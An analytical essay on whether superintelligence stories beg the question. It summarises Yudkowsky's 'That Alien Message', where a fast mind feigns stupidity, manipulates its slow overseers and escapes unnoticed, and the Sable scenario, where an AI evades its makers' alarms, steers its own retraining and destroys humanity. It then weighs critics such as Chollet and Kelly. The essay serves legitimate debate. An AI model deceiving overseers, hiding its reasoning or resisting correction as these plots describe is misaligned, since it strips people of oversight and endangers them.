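# Whether superintelligence stories beg the question by treating intelligence as a superpower

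## The stories and what the charge against them says

Superintelligence usually means a mind that does far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to produce such a mind, and who worry about it, often explain the worry with a story. In most versions, a fast, clever mind works out how its slower overseers live and think, tricks them, escapes and remakes the world as it likes. Critics reply that the storytellers beg the question by assuming what they ought to show, that more thinking always brings more power. Logic settles part of this dispute, but the larger part is about facts, such as how much a mind can learn from scant evidence and how far thought can replace experiments and materials.

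### Half a billion years in three days

Of these stories, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) has the most explicit numbers. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In his story, humans are in the position of the trapped, fast-thinking AI, and a race of slow aliens is in the position of its makers.

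The story takes place on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140 on our scale, and where one person in a thousand, instead of one in a million, is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every 1.005 seconds, each brightening or dimming by a factor of exactly 256. The changes look evenly spaced only from Earth, so somebody or something has aimed the display here. Each change carries one bit of information, because a star can either brighten or dim.

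Nearly the whole planet sets to work. People soon notice that the bits fall into groups of 32, each made of four groups of eight, and that after 16,384 bits (a little under five hours) the sequence starts over with small changes, which suggests the rows of a picture. The flickering stops after 256 rows of 512 cells, each 32 bits long. That is 4,194,304 bits, which take about 49 days at the stated rate.

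After ten years without another picture, two theories remain. In one, the picture is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step under a fixed rule. To catch theories that fit the data only in hindsight, researchers show bright students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to rule out the automaton theory. The objects in it have moved slightly. Physicists write down equations of motion and correct them after the third picture, because it takes three snapshots to get information about acceleration. The fourth picture adds little. The fifth, forty years after the first, looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

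Yudkowsky interrupts the story here to argue that even Einstein used evidence very wastefully. He also makes the much-disputed claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. When the story resumes, millennia have passed, and the pictures show tentacled beings moving objects and making signs, trying to teach humanity the word "rock". The humans conclude that they live in a simulation on the aliens' computer, and that the aliens are not very intelligent, since their Einsteins are about as smart as human undergraduates. They decide to escape, and to act stupid in the meantime. Most of humanity goes into cryonic suspension, frozen in the hope of later revival, while nine cloned geniuses at a time look after the planet. A million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply.

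The humans take half an hour of alien time to study alien psychology and talk their keepers into giving them internet access, then five minutes to learn the network's protocols. They read the aliens' physics papers and spend about a century of their own time on the alien version of protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. They send disguised orders to laboratories that make such molecules, and use stolen money to hire an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that come in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build a second generation, which builds a third. The humans can then act at something like their own speed, and the aliens have "never suspected a thing".

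In Yudkowsky's story, three days pass for the aliens while half a billion years pass for the humans. Half a billion years is about 183 billion days, so the speed ratio, meaning the units of thinking time that the fast mind has for each unit its overseers have, is about 60 billion to one. An alien second lasts some 1,900 human years. The ten years between pictures last five thousandths of a second for the aliens, a plausible gap between the frames of a fast video camera, so the figures are reasonably consistent. The century of work on protein folding takes a twentieth of a second for the aliens.

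Nine people awake at a time for half a billion years add up to 4.5 billion person-years. The eight billion people now alive accumulate that many in about seven months. The long middle of the story therefore contains an ordinary amount of thinking for a planet. It is extraordinary because the overseers have only three days to notice it.

Yudkowsky also rules out the mechanism that most people associate with superintelligence, an intelligence explosion, in which an AI's ability rises rapidly because each improvement helps it make the next one. Whenever anyone in the story tries to build a powerful AI, the hardware melts. He explains that he needs this rule to keep flesh-and-blood people around for seventy years. His heroes therefore never make a mind better than their own, and they win by speed, numbers and coordination. Coordination may be the most generous of the advantages he gives them,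 because a hundred million caretakers, born one after another into the crew, all keep to a single secret plan without revealing it.

### Other stories of the same kind

In 2024 Arthur Frost adapted the story for an animated video, and Yudkowsky reviewed the adaptation. Frost kept the plot but reduced the speed difference between the humans and the aliens. A million years of human work now takes barely three alien hours, a ratio of about three billion to one, which is a twentieth of the original. Frost also removed the melting hardware, but neither change affects the outcome.

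Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, later wrote a story set much closer to our own world, which makes up one of the three parts of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a fictional company called Galvanic develops an AI named Sable, which kills off humanity with a laboratory-made cancer. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of changes drawn up by the makers of a video version, gives the book's own figures. Sable runs for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do the computing for modern AI. It thinks in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and each chip produces a hundred of them a second, for a total of more than a trillion. If one vector is worth one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need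 fourteen thousand years to think as much.

That works out at between five and eight million to one, depending on whether the person's sleep counts. This ratio is different in kind from the one in the alien story, because a hundred vectors a second is only thirty times faster than 200 words a minute, and the rest of the advantage comes from 200,000 chips working in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the chips share memories and whatever they learn, so adding up their output is more meaningful than it would be for 200,000 strangers. Still, thirty looks like the fairer figure for a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

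The book's online *Resources for Part II* says that the Sable scenario is not a prediction. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, complains that parables and fiction are used in place of evidence.

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes his claim that believers in the theory regard intelligence as "a kind of superpower" that gives its owners almost supernatural control over their surroundings. Chollet gave the science-fiction film *Transcendence* (2014) as an example.

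In his reply, Yudkowsky did not reject the word "superpower". He said that Chollet's sentence is a good description of a human as a chimpanzee would see one, and that plenty of people would call intelligence the human superpower whatever they think of an intelligence explosion. (The first chapter of the 2025 book is titled "Humanity's Special Power", according to its online *Resources for Chapter 1*.) He set the film aside because popular images have no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion is possible or probable, just as the sales of Deepak Chopra's books have no bearing on quantum mechanics. That seems right about *Transcendence*, but it is less help with the flickering stars or Sable, since those stories come from the theory's leading advocate rather than Hollywood.

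### Begging the question

To beg the question is to argue from a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion would grant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives two relevant forms. In the cruder form, the premise restates the conclusion, as when someone argues that free speech benefits the state because letting people speak freely is in the community's interest. The subtler form relies on a disputed term. Suppose everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but not that capital punishment is murder. Someone who then argues "capital punishment requires murdering people, so it is wrong" is, in the encyclopedia's phrase, "smuggling in as settled a question that remains open".

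The reasoning is valid in both forms, because the conclusion must be true if the premise is. The encyclopedia therefore classes begging the question as an epistemic fault rather than a logical one, meaning that the argument gives a doubter no new reason to believe its conclusion.

As an argument about AI, the stories come down to this:

1. A mind with advantage S over its overseers would achieve X.
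2. A future AI will have advantage S over its human overseers.
3. So a future AI will achieve X.

In the alien story, S is a ratio of 60 billion to one, together with high intelligence and perfect discipline, and X is secret escape followed by control of the aliens' world. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny one of them or ask what supports it. Step 2 is a forecast about technology, and no event in the plot bears on it. The charge applies to step 1. In the story, S leads to X because Yudkowsky wrote the plot that way. He could as easily have written that an alien technician noticed odd traffic on the network, or that the vials produced a smelly paste.

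A reader commenting under the story pointed out that people also try to decode a message from the stars in Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, with a completely different outcome. The two writers chose opposite endings for nearly the same situation, and neither ending is evidence of what a real civilisation would manage.

Yudkowsky had made the general point himself a year earlier in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), where he wrote that a story is never a rational attempt at analysis, because a storyteller cannot spread probability over several outcomes. He illustrates this with a mock adventure whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. A novel written this way would be unreadable, so the novelist picks one weapon, and the reader forgets that there was a choice.

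In the same essay, Yudkowsky admits to a lapse. During a discussion of intelligence explosions, someone argued that computer interfaces to the brain might not add much intelligence, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced but not very powerful character in a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky replied that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware. He then caught himself, because Blumenthal never existed, and concluded that the issue has to be argued in its own right. By the same reasoning, an enhanced mind in a novel is no evidence of how much power intelligence gives, whether the character is weak or strong.

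Step 1 could still be true. People may have reasons to believe it that don't come from fiction, such as the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky uses most readily. If their belief rests on such reasons, a story only illustrates them and doesn't beg the question. The charge holds against a reader who believes step 1 because the story made it vivid, and against a writer who offers the story instead of a reason.

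The fallacy is harder to spot when it works through a disputed term. "Superintelligence" starts out meaning a mind that is much better than ours at mental tasks, but it can slide into meaning a mind that gets whatever it wants. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay that treats the limits of superintelligence as an open question, begins by observing that people often tacitly assume its power will be practically unbounded. Once that assumption is part of the word's meaning, step 1 is true by definition, but it becomes much harder to show at step 2 that anyone will ever build such a mind.

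The speed ratios show the same trade-off. At 60 billion to one, most readers will probably grant that the fast side could achieve a great deal. But that ratio is about ten thousand times what Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable with all its chips combined, and two billion times what they give it on a single chip. If S is only thirty to one, step 2 is easy to believe, but step 1 needs a proper argument. A story can make both steps feel safe if the reader pictures the large advantage at step 1 and the small one at step 2.

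### Three things that more thinking might buy

"Returns to cognition" here means how much more a mind can achieve with each increase in the speed, quality or amount of its thinking. A story may take high returns for granted in any of three separate areas: learning from evidence, acting on the world, and improving oneself.

Of the stories, *That Alien Message* treats learning most carefully. The scientists favor a wrong theory, test their models on held-out data, and revise. Their returns are high, since they work out most of a foreign physics from a few pictures. But the plot also contains a bottleneck, a step that extra thinking does not speed up. A planet full of Einsteins spends ten years unable to decide between the five-dimensional theory and the automaton, and can do so only after receiving 128 new bits, about two minutes of flickering. As one commenter objected, the scientists also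 work from thousands of years of established science, though the commenter allowed that an AI able to read the internet would have the same advantage.

Yudkowsky grants his characters much more when they act. In the second half of the story, nobody backs a wrong plan. The persuasion works, the break-in goes unnoticed, the laboratories fill the orders, the hired alien does as asked and the molecules assemble as designed. If any of these steps had failed in a way the aliens could see, they might have switched off the simulation. By contrast, Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* argues that designers make things by trying an idea, failing and modifying it, and that no amount of superintelligence could simulate the behaviour of real materials well enough to avoid this process.

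The story's own arithmetic gives this view some support. Waiting for a way to answer, winning over the aliens and learning their protocols take about three quarters of an hour by the alien clock, or one per cent of the three days. Most of the other 99 per cent is presumably spent waiting for laboratories and the post. If so, the humans spend nearly all of the half a billion years waiting, and thinking twice as fast would only have made the wait seem twice as long. They benefit from their speed by getting the first vials right.

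The third matter is self-improvement, which the melting hardware removes. The Sable story includes several forms of it. Sable builds up so many thoughts about how to think that it ends up with something like a new language, which its makers' alarms fail to catch. It also tries to steer its next round of training by repeating the thoughts it wants later copies to have. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as only one input to the broader question of how a thinking system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation. He pointed out that programs for the board game Go had recently improved very quickly without redesigning themselves.

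A person can consistently expect high returns in one of these matters and low returns in the others, so a criticism that applies to one may not apply to another. Chollet's essay addresses the theory of the intelligence explosion and its portrayal in films. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized the general expectation of an AI takeover in a 2017 essay on his website, The Technium. He argued in part that minds are bundles of different abilities, so a squirrel can outdo any human at remembering where it left several thousand acorns and still be less capable in other ways. The economist Robin Hanson disputes the local explosion, in which a single project improves so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. All three criticize the wider theory or its popular image, and their arguments don't depend on the story of the flickering star.

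The exception is titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name. titotal's *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) opens by quoting the apple passage from Yudkowsky's text and then investigates it. The two lines of attack are nearly independent. Even if Chollet is right that no AI will ever improve itself explosively, the nine caretakers would still escape, since they never tried to. And an AI that needs a thousand experiments where Yudkowsky's needs three frames might still improve itself explosively, even if titotal is right about the apple.

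## Chollet and Kelly: intelligence depends on its surroundings

François Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argues against the idea of a "brain in jar", a mind that could be made smarter without limit while everything around it stayed the same. Chollet sees ability as a property of brain, body, tools and culture working together. If so, a better brain helps only as far as the other parts allow, and the stories' assumption that a large enough mental advantage brings control of the world is unjustified.

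Chollet argues that intelligence is specialised for the life of a particular species, such as an octopus or a human. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not last a few days, since it is built to use hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. He adds that brains need an upbringing, and cites feral children, who grow up without human company and, on his account, can no longer pick up language when they return. A gifted person 10,000 years ago would have had a language of fewer than 5,000 words, no writing and few hard problems to practise on. He concludes that most human intelligence is outside the skull, in books, computers, mathematics and science.

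If that is right, someone with an exceptional brain in ordinary surroundings should do only somewhat better than their neighbours. Chollet thinks this is what we see, because people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world or solve the great outstanding problems. He adds that none of the billions of people who have lived has designed a mind greater than their own. In his view, civilisation might eventually do so, but the resulting AIs would contribute to civilisation like the rest of us, and would be no more able to produce their successors alone.

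The last part of the essay is about how fast self-improving systems progress. Many already exist. Robots make better robots, and science produces instruments for doing more science. Chollet holds that such systems advance linearly or level off, because some other part always becomes a bottleneck. In his judgement, physics progressed about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. The numbers of programmers and transistors have grown exponentially for decades, yet he finds computers only a little more useful each decade. This part matters most for superintelligence stories, because someone could accept his points about octopuses and feral children and still expect an AI to improve faster and faster once it had learned about its surroundings, but not if bottlenecks always prevent that acceleration.

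Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI goes through Chollet's essay almost passage by passage. He tries to show only that Chollet's arguments fail to rule out an intelligence explosion, not that one will happen.

### No free lunch, and a coin

Chollet supports his claim that no intelligence is general with the "no free lunch" theorem, a result from the 1990s. Under this theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when its results are averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally.

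Three coin tosses, which have eight possible sequences, illustrate why. Suppose someone sees the first two tosses and has to guess the third. Each of the four possible openings (HH, HT, TH and TT) can be followed by heads or tails, so any rule for guessing is right in exactly one of the two cases. Over all eight sequences, every rule, however clever, is right four times.

Yudkowsky answers that our universe does not serve up all sequences equally often. He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that a coin has some fixed tendency to land heads, and that at the outset every tendency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability that the next toss is heads comes to

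(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at one half before any tosses and at three quarters after two heads. It gives the sequence HHH a probability of 1/4 and HHT only 1/12. Because the eight possible sequences are not equally likely, someone who bets on whichever side is ahead will be right about the third toss two times in three. After a thousand heads in a row, the rule puts the chance of tails at 1 in 1,002. Someone who believed all sequences were equally likely would still put it at one half, and could not learn anything about the next toss from the earlier ones.

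Laplace's rule assumes very little about a coin at the start, yet it predicts almost as well as a rule made for that particular coin. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, someone who already knows this can give the right probability from the first toss. Laplace's rule gets close to three quarters within about a dozen tosses and to 73% within a couple of hundred, and it would work just as well for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. But if the tosses keep repeating HTT, its estimate for heads only approaches one third, while a person spots the repetition and predicts every toss. Yudkowsky places Solomonoff induction beyond the person. It is an ideal, uncomputable method that weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. So learners can reasonably be ordered from narrow to general, as long as the world has patterns in it.

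Researchers can check that the world has patterns and that very different problems share them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used a measure called Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a program much shorter than the data themselves. For a random string of bits, the chance that a program saves at least 20 bits is at most about 1 in 500,000. But small neural networks could compress the answers in most of the real data sets that Goldblum and colleagues tried. They also rearranged tables of data, on topics such as airline delays and advertising clicks, into the shape of pictures and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned to make predictions, although such tables have no spatial layout.

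Chollet had already given up the strong reading of the theorem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he grants that its assumption of an even spread of problems does not fit our universe, whose laws of physics make it a specialised environment. His remaining point is about people, who are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map. Asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest methods a programmer could write. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three, and are effectively helpless in four. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which evolved for running on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but would not survive on Venus or in interstellar space.

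This makes human minds look less general than we like to think. It is an awkward reason for calm about AI, though, because a machine could do better wherever humans have a blind spot. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who shares Chollet's view of human specialisation, likes to say that people are terrible at chess. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even the former world champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They want the field to aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Such a system would be a superintelligence, or close to one, whether or not its makers called it "general". Chollet himself wrote in 2019 that there is no reason in principle to treat human learning efficiency as an upper limit.

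Goldfeder and colleagues make a better argument against breadth. With a fixed amount of energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should beat one that spreads itself over many. But the AI in a takeover story can use far more energy than a human brain, and a broad mind can also make narrow tools. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports a related reply to LeCun from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis finds it remarkable that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747.

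### Octopus bodies and self-taught Go

Yudkowsky is not much troubled by the octopus. Perhaps the part of the brain that controls movement can learn only a human body, like a rule that predicts 73% heads however the coin lands. Or perhaps it can adapt slowly, like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That rule also begins at 73%, but after a thousand tosses of the 7% coin, its prediction would fall to about 13%. Either way, people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to drive cars. Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs some experience to apply general principles to a particular problem, but we can't infer from this whether it needs three days or three decades.

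He makes a similar argument about the feral children. Human children nearly always grow up among other humans, so natural selection did not favor minds that develop without company. The absence of such minds does not prove that they are impossible, just as the absence of animals with wheels does not prove that cars are impossible. This seems right about what engineers might build, but it does not refute Chollet's description of actual humans.

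AlphaGo Zero is a harder case for Chollet. People developed strategy for the board game Go over many generations, and no human, however talented, could reinvent it alone and then beat professionals. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from a large collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than any human. A learner can therefore do without a culture's accumulated knowledge in at least one field where humans depend on it completely.

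It is unclear how far this extends beyond Go. A computer can test Go strategies by playing as many games as its owners will pay for, since every game ends in a win or a loss, but a chemist has to make a new molecule to find out whether it works. Chollet wrote in 2019 that he knew of no application of AlphaGo or its successors outside board games. He also described OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. It beat top players, but once the public could play against it, people below champion level needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

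Later AI systems became much broader in a different way, by learning from human writing. In *Three modes of cognition*, Kelly (2026) says that language models have a "book-smartness" that already greatly exceeds human capabilities, and he attributes it to their having read nearly everything. This partly supports each side. The breadth came from culture, as Chollet would expect, but the models could absorb that culture on a scale no human can.

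### Why geniuses don't run the world

Chollet argues that if intelligence were what mattered, the most intelligent people would lead lives far outside the normal range. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, partly agrees. He says some individuals have changed history, but rarely through intelligence alone, and mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult.

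Yudkowsky borrows his answer from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who named von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. A list of names is weak evidence, since anyone can list clever people who achieved nothing. Base rates are more useful. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong discussion of Chollet's essay, one reader argued that millions of people have IQs above 150 and hardly any of them win a Nobel Prize or a Fields Medal. But there are very few such prizes. If three million people had IQs that high and they won all of a thousand great prizes, 99.97% of them would still have none. So cleverness could improve the odds of winning enormously even though few very clever people win.

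Yudkowsky's main objection is that humans differ too little from one another for us to learn much from the comparison. Einstein did not have a brain a hundred times the normal size or ten thousand times as fast. He could not have had complicated new mental machinery either, because sexual reproduction would break it up. If an adaptation needs ten parts and half the population carries each one, only one person in 1,024 gets the full set. All humans are therefore "the same make and model of car", and the best of them do not mark the limit of what is possible, since AlphaGo Zero went beyond all human limits in Go.

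That means we can't treat what human geniuses have achieved as the limit of what intelligence can do, but we still don't know how much more a mind much larger or faster than any human's would achieve. If humans are nearly all alike, comparing them with one another can't support a high estimate or a low one. Yudkowsky says that it is easy to imagine a world in which von Neumann is no more impressive than he was here and a mind a hundred times larger gets a great deal done. It is also easy to imagine a world in which the larger mind doesn't achieve much more than he did.

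Yudkowsky cites Kasparov versus the World when discussing whether one mind could outdo a civilisation. In this chess game, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Human brains evidently do not combine very well. But Kasparov had learned chess from the same books and rivals as everybody else, so the game shows more about the inefficiency of committees than about what a mind could do without a civilisation behind it.

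### Growing effort and steady results

Chollet also claims that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky finds this startling and offers a thought experiment. If AI researchers ran a thousand times faster inside a virtual world, with computers but no new physics or biology experiments, progress might go 50 times faster. If only the computers ran a thousand times faster, progress might go at most five times faster.

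These guesses depend on how much of the work cannot go any faster. If that share is f, speeding up everything else a thousandfold makes the whole job 1 / (f + (1 − f)/1000) times as fast. Yudkowsky's estimate of 50 allows for losing 95% of the extra speed, but it still requires f to be about 2%. Waiting for computers and results could then take up no more than a fiftieth of the job, even after the researchers had rearranged their work to suit the faster pace. If f is 20%, the whole job goes only five times as fast. Yudkowsky gives no evidence that the share is as small as 2%, and Chollet gives none for the near-zero gain that his remark implies.

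Chollet and Yudkowsky agree more about the history of science than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that progress in recent decades has been no better than steady. He blames bureaucracy and the need for every new human to learn everything from the beginning, and he would not expect either problem to affect a single AI that can copy what it knows. He cites world GDP as evidence against the wider claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially. He argues that the economy did not run out of wheat in 1200 because people have kept finding ways around shortages. Barak also disagrees with Chollet here, saying that science has been accelerating because its results, such as computer simulations, help to produce more science.

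GDP growth does refute the general claim, but GDP is a poor measure of discovery because it also grows when more people and machines do the same work as before. Nobody in this exchange has a unit of scientific progress, so "linear" and "accelerating" are both impressions. If Chollet's impression is right, and exponentially growing effort has produced only steady results, then each researcher adds less than the one before. Some of that decline comes from the time and effort it takes to train people and get them to work together, which AI might largely avoid. The rest presumably comes from the problems getting harder, which would slow an AI too. The argument depends a great deal on how much of the decline comes from each cause, and neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky estimates this.

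### Kelly's five counter-claims

Kevin Kelly published his own attack in April 2017, some months before Chollet. Kelly lists five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover, says none of them is based on evidence, and counters with five "heresies" that he considers better supported.

| What Kelly thinks believers assume | What Kelly puts in its place |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
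| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the copying of human thought in other materials |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

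Much of Kelly's argument rests on his first counter-claim, that intelligence is not a ladder with a mouse near the bottom, Einstein further up and an AI about to climb past. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. Kelly similarly expects AI to become hundreds of new kinds of mind that are better than us at some tasks and worse at others. He notes that machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average human at everything physical.

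Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He says superintelligence could exist even if all five counter-claims are true, because it only has to outperform us and need not be human-like or unlimited. He also argues that we can still compare intelligences even if intelligence has many dimensions. For example, playing center field in baseball takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, and every major-league center fielder is better than Felten at all of them.

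A reader objected that we know what the skills of a center fielder are, whereas nobody has a complete list for intelligence. The objection is fair, and Kelly emphasizes it in later essays. The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition* (2025) compares today's theorists of intelligence to the early students of electricity, who were brilliant and mostly wrong. But Felten's argument doesn't need a complete list, because "smarter than humans" has a clear enough meaning if a machine outperforms people on every test anyone can devise. In the meantime, AI's strengths may be very uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* therefore argues that an AI that fails at something obvious may still have outstanding general intelligence, and that one that excels on an IQ test may lack broad ability.

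Kelly argues that reason is probably finite, because science knows of no infinite physical quantity, and he asks why humans could not already be at the maximum. Finiteness is easy to grant, but Yudkowsky's stock reply to such arguments is that a supernova is not infinitely hot either. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) explains why an upper bound does little to rule out an intelligence explosion. If chess programs are scored so that perfect play counts as 1, a program that improves from 0.9 to 0.99 gains only 0.09. Measured by 1/(1 − score), the same improvement is from 10 to 100. Hutter thinks the interesting question is where humans fall on the scale, because if there is enough room above us, we might experience an explosion even though intelligence has an upper bound.

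Chollet has since argued that there is little room for intelligence to improve beyond the human level. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes a post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into understanding. Chollet compares improving it to making a ball rounder, and beyond some point the ball is round enough. As Towell reports the argument, Chollet thinks humans are already close to that point and can get most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook can store 500 variables but does not let anyone consider them all at once, and that the interactions that determine a protein's shape have to be considered together.

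Even if the aliens in Yudkowsky's story learned as efficiently as possible, they would still lose, because the humans beat them with time and numbers. So Chollet's bound on learning efficiency applies to how good a mind can get, but does not limit how many such minds a computer can run or how fast it can run them.

### Thinkism

Only Kelly's fifth counter-claim bears directly on the stories. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, and he coined it in *Thinkism*, a September 2008 post on The Technium. The post criticizes a specific plot, in which a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves protein folding in a few more, emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives by FedEx a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly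 took the plot from people who looked forward to the singularity, the point at which self-improving AI makes progress too fast to foresee. It is nearly the same as the plot of the second half of *That Alien Message*, which Yudkowsky published that year.

Kelly imagines such an AI arriving in 2045 and says that "not much" would happen the next day. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading all the literature and thinking hard, because the literature does not contain the necessary data. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because researchers have to wait for the cells' metabolism. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

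In the 2017 essay, Kelly argues that simulations don't remove the need for slow real-world tests. A simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. To find out whether it left out something important, researchers have to compare it with the real thing, which again takes calendar time. He accepts that simulations can narrow down the promising options and that AI will significantly speed up discovery, but he denies that the discoveries will be instant.

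The collider example goes too far, because theorists do sometimes find new things in old data. The core of the argument, that thinking can't supply missing data, holds up better. But it doesn't rule out a very fast AI. In the scenario Kelly mocks, the AI already has all the published science, and the plot allows two days for delivery by post. Kelly needs to show that the existing data are too thin to design a working molecule, or that the first several attempts would fail. He gives good reasons to expect this in the study of ageing and cancer, but no specific argument that it also holds for protein design.

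Yudkowsky makes the opposite leap in his reply to Chollet. He supposes an agent smart enough to work out which chemical sequence would produce a protein of any shape it wants, and immediately adds that it could build its own biology and whatever molecular machinery physics permits. Getting from knowing a protein's shape to having a working factory made of proteins would take a lot more work, and "thinkism" is a good name for skipping that work.

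Despite his mockery, Kelly ends the 2017 essay by saying that he could be wrong, that the chance of a singularity is greater than zero, and that engineers should work on making AI friendly. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which he says deserves some preparation but should not direct all our policy.

### Chimpanzees, brains and culture

Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why arguments like Chollet's don't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are also only parts of a larger system. Their intelligence depends on their bodies and surroundings, and a chimpanzee brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, yet humans still walked on the Moon. In response to Kelly's claim that intelligence has many dimensions, and to the example of the octopus's different abilities, Yudkowsky observes that we have nuclear weapons and octopuses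 do not, and that anyone who dislikes calling this an intelligence gap may call it something else.

The comparison with our ancestors shows that the argument "Intelligence depends on its surroundings, so no mind can become vastly more powerful than another" is invalid, because its premise was true of them and its conclusion turned out false. How far the comparison also supports large returns to cognition depends on where human power comes from.

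There is a good case that human abilities come from better brains. Chimpanzees have lived among humans, sometimes in human homes, surrounded by our tools and language, and none has learned engineering. A creature needs a certain kind of brain to absorb culture. Yudkowsky also points out that human ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, although a mutation spreads only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He infers that each addition to brain size brought larger benefits than the last. But this is evidence about reproductive success in small bands of hominids, which is different from power over the world.

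The case for culture rests on the timing of human achievements. Our species is around 200,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains like ours made stone tools and lived in small groups. Nearly all of our most impressive achievements came in the last 10,000 years. Brains barely changed, so they cannot explain the difference between a hunter of 50,000 years ago and an astronaut. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about machines. It argues that the picture of a single vast mind raising itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong, and that the next leap in intelligence will come from many minds interacting, as earlier leaps did.

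One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports Chollet and Kelly's view. To explain how a cleverer mind can seem magical, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in 1517. They could study every part and still not see that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. The example shows that people can fail to recognise a plan even with the blueprint in front of them. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017, so the difference is entirely due to five centuries of accumulated knowledge, much of it from experiments. His remark that no human could reinvent Go alone also supports their view.

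It is probably a mistake to ask whether brains or culture contributed more to human power. A human brain without culture produces, in Chollet's phrase, "a hairless ape", and a chimpanzee with access to culture gets very little from it. Since each factor is nearly useless without the other, we can't credit either with a percentage of the result, just as we can't credit a field's width with a percentage of its area. The comparison can support the claim that, at least once, a change in brains that was modest by evolutionary standards made an enormous change in power possible. It provides little evidence about speed, because the power arrived perhaps 190,000 years after the brains did. It is also a single case, so nobody can use it to predict what the next improvement would bring.

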